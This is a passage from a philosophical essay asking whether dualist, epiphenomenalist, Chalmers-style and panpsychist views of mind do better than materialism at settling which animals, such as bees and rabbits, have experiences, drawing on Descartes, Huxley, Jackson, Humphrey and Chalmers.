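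So this consequence is hard to accept, but it is not a contradiction, and not every materialist has to accept it. A functionalist who thinks that "experience" means having a certain function can say that a bee with that function has experiences, but she then has to defend the definition against everyone who finds zombies conceivable. Even for type-B materialists, the consequence depends on claims that could turn out to be false. Bees may lack F, in which case they definitely feel nothing. Or Shea's approach, or some better account of how concepts refer, may show that "experience" referred to F all along.

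Birch does not treat his conclusion as a refutation either, because he thinks it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of mind for leaving us in a bleak position about animals. At most, he says, the bleakness may give us a reason to hope that some other view is true.

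## Do the alternatives to materialism do better with animals?

For a dualist, there is presumably a fact about whether a bee feels a burn, however we use our words. Anyone who is sure there must be such a fact will see this as an advantage over the type-B materialism of Papineau and Carruthers. But the dualist still has to say which animals have experiences and how we could find out.

### Souls for all, for some or for none

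Descartes thought that human and animal bodies are machines of the same kind, but that a human being also has a soul, which thinks and can move the body. Philosophers call this view interactionist dualism because it holds that mind and body act on each other. On this view, the question about the bee is whether it also has a soul. Descartes discusses animals at length in a letter of November 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle, included in his *Correspondence*.

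Descartes began by noting that we walk, eat and fend off blows without thinking, and that when we fall we put out our hands even if we have resolved not to. If our bodies can do all this without thought, he argued, an animal that does the same gives no sign of having a soul. Doing it better than we do is no sign of a soul either, since a clock tells the time better than we can judge it. Descartes thought that honeybees, and swallows returning in spring, work like clocks.

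Descartes accepted only language as evidence of thought, meaning words or signs that are about something and do more than express a passion such as hunger or fear. He thought a magpie that had learned to greet its mistress for a titbit was only expressing its hope of eating. People born deaf invent signs for their thoughts, but he knew of no animal that had done so.

Descartes then considered the objection that animals, since they have organs much like ours, may also have thoughts, though of a much less perfect kind. He replied that if they thought as we do, they would have immortal souls as we do. He saw no reason to believe this of some animals and not others, and he could not believe it of oysters and sponges. So he concluded that no animals have such souls.

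In February 1649 Descartes told the English philosopher Henry More that nobody could prove that animals lack thought, because "the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts". But he thought it more probable that worms, flies and caterpillars move like machines than that they all have immortal souls.

According to this argument, rabbits have no soul because sponges are unlikely to have one. Brown and Key call this a slippery slope in *Foundations of Human and Animal Sensory Awareness* (2023). A biologist may be unsure whether a lungfish has lungs in the sense that mammals do, but that does not mean that either every animal has lungs or none does. Brown and Key contrast Descartes with Thomas Willis, an Oxford physician who published a study of brain anatomy in 1664. Willis distinguished the nerve circuits behind reflexes from those behind voluntary movement, so he had a reason to attribute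 consciousness to some animals but not others.

According to Brown and Key, Descartes could not draw such a line because he thought that anything able to feel must also be able to judge, to will and to be aware of itself. On that view, nothing can be slightly conscious. But when More objected that babies do not talk either, Descartes answered that he credited them with minds because they have the same nature as adults. Rabbits share much of that nature, and he did not explain why this partial resemblance gave no reason to credit them with minds too.

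### Did Descartes deny that animals feel?

In his February letter to More, Descartes said he denied animals thought, but not life or sensation, "in so far as that depends on a part of the body". Scholars still disagree about what he meant.

Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, separates seven claims that people attribute to Descartes: that animals are machines, are automata, do not think, have no language, have no self-consciousness, have no consciousness, and feel nothing. According to *Descartes on Animals* (1992), nobody disputes that Descartes held the first five. Cottingham argues that he did not hold the last, which critics have called monstrous. In the seventeenth century "automaton" probably meant only something that moves itself, and Descartes called the human body a machine too. He also wrote of the fear, hope and joy of dogs, horses and monkeys. *Does Descartes deny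 consciousness to animals?* argues that he could have allowed animals even phenomenal consciousness.

I think the evidence against Cottingham's reading is stronger. In a letter to the French friar Marin Mersenne, Descartes wrote that pain exists only in the understanding. He could explain the outward movements that accompany pain in us, and he thought that animals have only those movements and not "pain in the strict sense". His remark to More fits this if by sensation he meant only what happens in the sense organs and nerves. Cottingham admits that his reading clashes with Descartes's dualism. If everything is either a thinking soul or extended matter, and animals have no souls, an animal's hunger can only be movements of its body.

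A strict dualist of this kind must therefore say that the rabbit either has a soul or feels nothing when it burns its paw. Descartes saw a practical benefit in the second answer, because it clears people of any suspicion of crime when they kill and eat animals.

### A present-day dualist on insects

The philosopher Michael Huemer believes in souls for reasons that include qualia and free will. In *Disembodied Souls Are People, Too* (2024), he argues that each of us has already lived infinitely many lives and will live infinitely many more. In his view, a soul still exists between lives but is unconscious, so he has a reason to care about bodies and brains even though he thinks experiences belong to the soul. He says he does not know whether a person can be reborn as a "non-intelligent" animal.

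Huemer has changed his mind somewhat about insects. In *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan recalls that Huemer used to be highly confident that they are not conscious. *Michael Huemer is Wrong About Insects* lists the three reasons he gave in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* (2018): insects have no nociceptors, their nervous systems are vastly simpler than ours, and they keep using a crushed leg. The first is false, and the third comes from the 1984 paper that later experiments have undermined.

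In a conversation with the writer Matthew Adelstein, published on Bet On It as *Ethics and Insecticide*, Huemer says he had been thinking that "bugs are not sentient" but is not completely sure. He suspects that a brain must reach some minimum size or sophistication to be sentient. Insects' brains, he says, are about a millionth the size of ours, so if awareness comes in degrees, they may have a millionth as much of it, or none. That ratio is about right for the number of neurons in a fruit fly, but a bee has roughly one neuron for every 90,000 of ours.

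A dualist like Huemer can reasonably think nociceptors matter if a soul can feel a burn only when a brain signals one, though a reader commenting under *Michael Huemer is Wrong About Insects* found this odd. But the theory of souls doesn't specify how large or sophisticated the brain must be. Huemer's reasons for doubting that bees feel anything are the ones a materialist would give, and he would have to revise them in the same way if the biology turned out differently.

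Interactionism suggests a test that materialists lack. Huemer thinks that free will requires minds with causal powers beyond those of the particles in our bodies. If a soul moves an animal's body, physical causes cannot fully explain everything that happens in the animal's brain. So if a complete physical model of a bee predicted everything it did, we would know that no soul was moving it. The simulated flies are far from being complete models of this kind.

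But nobody has found such a gap in a human brain either, so the test gives us no more reason to believe in our own souls than in a bee's. Descartes expected the gap to show in speech because he thought no machine could reply appropriately to whatever people said to it, but computer programs now do this rather well.

### Huxley's frogs

T. H. Huxley agreed with Descartes that animals are machines but thought they feel. In his 1874 lecture on whether animals are automata, he described what frogs can do after losing parts of their nervous system. A frog with a severed spinal cord pulls its foot away when someone irritates the skin, though a person with the same injury would report feeling nothing there. A frog without the front part of its brain does not feed itself, but it swims when thrown into water. If it sits on your hand and you slowly turn the hand over, it climbs across the edge and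 balances on the back of the hand. If you put a book in front of it and prod it, it jumps to one side of the book.

Huxley concluded that the nervous system produces behaviour without help from consciousness. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to drive it. He extended this view, called epiphenomenalism, to people. He still thought animals were probably conscious, because human brains are so much like theirs that consciousness was unlikely to have appeared all at once in human beings.

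So an epiphenomenalist can hold that rabbits feel pain. But the frog experiments do not show that pain has no effects. If a damaged frog can jump past a book without feeling anything, then feeling is not necessary for that jump, but it may still play a part when an undamaged frog jumps. The damaged frogs also did less than healthy ones, and nobody can tell from this whether the loss of feeling was part of the reason.

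### Pain, pleasure and the polar bear's coat

William James argued against epiphenomenalism that pains and pleasures fit our biological needs too well to have no effect on behavior. If they had no effect, burning could just as easily have felt delightful and breathing agonizing, since animals would have behaved the same way.

Jackson, who defended epiphenomenalism in 1982, replied to the simpler evolutionary objection that qualia would not have evolved if they did not help animals survive. A polar bear's thick coat helps it survive by keeping it warm, but the coat's weight slows the bear down. This doesn't refute Darwin, because the weight is an unavoidable by-product of having a warm coat. Jackson thought that qualia are likewise by-products of brain processes that help animals survive.

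This may explain why we have qualia at all, but it does not answer James's objection. A warm coat had to be heavy, given the materials available. The epiphenomenalist has no similar explanation of why the brain process that makes a rabbit pull its paw away has to produce something unpleasant. She can say that a basic law of nature connects the two, but then it is luck that the law connects avoiding harm with pain rather than pleasure.

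Interactionists and functionalists can explain the fit more easily. Interactionists hold that pain itself makes animals avoid things, so selection can favour animals in which burns cause pain. Functionalists define pain as the state that makes an animal avoid harm, so the fit is not a coincidence. A type-B materialist can say that pain affects behaviour because it is a brain process, but she has no explanation of why that process feels bad.

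### How far an epiphenomenalist can trust behaviour

If pain never causes behaviour, a limp may seem to be no evidence of pain. Jackson replied that we can reason from one effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect. A report of a football match in one newspaper is evidence that another newspaper reported it too, because the match caused both reports. In the same way, we can infer a process in the brain from the limp, and then infer the pain which that process produces.

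Jackson also argued that we can't conclude that pain causes avoidance just because it regularly precedes it. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist crossing the screen regularly precedes the image of John Wayne's head jerking back, but the first image doesn't cause the second, because the projector produces both.

The two steps work fairly well for rabbits. A rabbit's limp and its anatomy both suggest a process like the one behind a person's limp, and each of us knows from our own case that this process hurts. With bees the first step is harder because their neurons are so different. The second is harder still, because we would need to know whether a process with a similar function in a bee's brain also produces pain, and we cannot learn this from our own case. So an epiphenomenalist can treat behaviour as evidence of experience only to the extent that she has reason to think the kind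 of process causing it also produces experience.

Other minds are a harder problem for epiphenomenalists than for interactionists, though Jackson thought otherwise. An interactionist who knew what pain does could look for its effects directly, while an epiphenomenalist always has to infer a brain process from behavior and then pain from the brain process. She also has to explain how she knows that the brain process and pain are linked in her own case if her pain has no effect on what she says or writes about it. A similar worry later led Jackson to abandon the view.

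Jackson admitted that epiphenomenal qualia "do nothing, they explain nothing". He answered that evolution equipped us to understand only what we needed to in order to survive. He imagined intelligent sea slugs whose science works well for their surroundings. Tough-minded slugs think it describes everything, while soft-minded slugs suspect that it leaves something out but cannot say how the missing part fits in. Jackson thought we might be in the same position as the soft-minded slugs. If he was right, we might never learn which animals have qualia.

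### Must whatever evolved show in behaviour?

In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025), a materialist, argues against epiphenomenalism. He thinks experience is too surprising to be a by-product of complex brains. If it evolved by natural selection, it must have had effects that helped animals survive, and if selection could act on these effects, behavioural scientists should be able to detect them.

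He suspects the main effect is on how an animal regards itself. He proposes looking for animals that have a robust sense of self based on their sensations, seek out sensations for their own sake, recognise other selves, keep a sense of identity over time, and use their own minds to understand what others feel. On this evidence he thinks only mammals and birds are sentient. He thinks bees, octopuses and frogs have a global workspace but feel nothing. He also suggests that warm blood mattered because nerve signals travel about 5% faster for each extra degree Celsius, so the brains of mammals and birds could sustain feedback loops that colder brains could not.

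The evidence does not fit Humphrey's account neatly. Bumblebees that roll balls without a reward seem to be doing something for its own sake. They also warm their flight muscles to around 30°C before taking off, although the heat is mostly in the thorax, not the brain. It is also not obvious that rabbits imagine what other rabbits feel. Humphrey names chimpanzees, dogs and parrots as animals that show a sense of self, but rabbits are sentient on his account mainly because they are mammals.

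Humphrey's general argument is better than his list. Even a by-product usually has some effect. The weight of a polar bear's coat, for example, slows the bear down. A trait with no effects would be unlike anything else biologists study. But Humphrey moves too quickly from effects that selection can act on to effects that we can recognise. Selection acts on differences in survival whatever their cause, but a scientist has to know which differences in behaviour come from experience and which come from better information processing, and she can't learn that by watching two species that differ in both.

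### Chalmers's laws and the thermostat

Chalmers proposed that experience is as basic as mass or charge and that laws of nature link it to physical processes. Levine's objection to brute facts about experience does not apply to him, because a dualist does not expect to explain experience in physical terms. In his 1995 paper on the hard problem, Chalmers suggested three principles that such laws might follow:

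- **Structural coherence.** Where there is experience, the brain has information available for controlling behaviour, and the structure of the one matches the structure of the other. For example, the similarities between colours as we see them match the similarities in how our brains process them.
- **Organisational invariance.** Two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same kinds of experience, whatever they are made of.
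- **The double aspect of information.** Information, or at least some of it, has both a physical side and an experienced side.

Chalmers supported organisational invariance with a thought experiment in which surgeons add a silicon copy of part of your visual system, with a switch between the copy and the original. If the copy gave you a different experience, an apple might look red, then blue, then red again as they flipped the switch. But because the two circuits do the same job, your judgements would not change, and you would notice nothing. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the copy would give you the same experience.

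By this principle, Block's android Data has experiences if its organisation matches ours in enough detail. But we can't use the principle to decide whether bees have experiences, because no bee is organised like a person. Structural coherence is more useful. A bee that weighs its memory of heat against sugar has information available for controlling its behaviour, and if such availability always comes with experience, the bee has experiences. But we know only from our own case that the two go together, and to extend the link to a bee's brain we have to go beyond that evidence, as a materialist also must.

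The third principle covers bees and much else. In the same paper Chalmers suggested that a mouse processes information in simpler ways than a person and so has simpler experiences. In *The Conscious Mind* he went further down, through fish, slugs and simple neural networks to a thermostat, and asked where experience would disappear. A thermostat has only three states that matter, which turn on the heating, turn on the cooling or do nothing. So it might have three very simple experiences, with no thoughts or sense of self. Chalmers did not claim to have proved this, but he thought it less crazy than it sounds.

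Descartes started from the sponge and denied souls to every animal above it, while Chalmers starts from the mouse and finds no good place to stop on the way down. Neither argument includes a reason why a gradual series could not pass through borderline cases, so materialists who accept borderline experience can resist both. A dualist who thinks that experience is always definitely present or absent has more trouble, because any cut-off between the slug and the thermostat would look arbitrary.

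The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes judge a theory of consciousness by whether its implications for animals are plausible. By that standard, a theory that attributes experience to bees for the same reason it does to thermostats reveals little about bees.

### Experience everywhere

Panpsychists believe that experience, or some simple form of it, is a basic feature of matter. Many of them reach this view through Russellian monism. Physics describes how an electron affects other things but not its intrinsic nature, and on the panpsychist version of Russellian monism that nature is experience. This places experience inside the physical world and avoids the epiphenomenalist claim that qualia have no effects. It also seems to solve the puzzle about the first animal to feel anything, because on this view there was never a time without experience.

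But if all matter has experience, including the matter in a stone, we still do not know whether the bee feels its burn. The bee might contain billions of tiny subjects without being a subject itself, much as a crowd can contain many people with headaches without having a headache. We would still need to know which collections of matter make up a single subject.

James described the difficulty, which philosophers now call the combination problem, in 1890. If twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, he wrote, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however hard each man thinks and whether they stand in a row or are packed together. Humphrey quotes a 1929 encyclopaedia article on a theory that each atom has its own consciousness, in which the self would have to be "an amalgam of all these tiny units of awareness". The word "amalgam" doesn't explain how the units would combine.

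The combination problem also threatens the main attraction of panpsychism. Philip Goff, who later became one of its best-known defenders, argued in 2009 that we can conceive of all the tiny subjects in a person's brain existing without any larger subject. If the conceivability of zombies refutes materialism, the conceivability of this case seems to refute panpsychism too. A panpsychist can answer that the particles' experiences do combine but that we cannot see how, which is much like what a type-B materialist says about brain processes.

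Panpsychists could also propose laws about when experiences combine. Tye, who accepts only part of the view, requires a global workspace. Integrated information theory, which appeals to some panpsychists, holds that among overlapping systems only the one with the most phi, its measure of integration, is conscious. This rule probably makes the bee the subject, rather than its individual neurons or its hive, because the neurons in a bee's brain affect one another far more than the bees in a hive do. Without such a rule, a panpsychist could not explain why the bee feels and the hive, which chooses a new home through its members' dances, does not. But both rules come from theories about which brain processes matter, so the conclusion about the bee is no more certain than those theories.

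Panpsychism also wouldn't help us decide how to treat the bee. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in a 2026 review essay that if everything is conscious and some things have no moral status, consciousness is not enough for moral status. A panpsychist who wants to protect bees but not pebbles needs to know which things are subjects and perhaps which of them can suffer.

### What the rivals can answer

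Suppose that bees have F, the broadcasting function, but not N, the neurons that perform it in people. Papineau thinks there may then be no fact about whether bees feel anything. A dualist can say there is one, because a law of nature connects experience with either F or N. But F and N always occur together in people, so human reports can't show which one the law involves, and we may be unable to discover whether bees feel anything.

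Interactionism is the only one of these views that could give a new kind of answer to the question of which animals have experience, because a soul that moves a body should make a physical difference. So far there is no evidence of such a difference in people, so interactionists have to judge rabbits and bees by their brains and behaviour, as everyone else does. For epiphenomenalists and for dualists who accept laws such as Chalmers's, the question becomes which physical processes produce experience. If the law covers all information, then rabbits and bees have experience, but so do thermostats. Panpsychists hold that there is experience in the bee, but they still have to ask whether it belongs to the bee as a whole or only to its parts.
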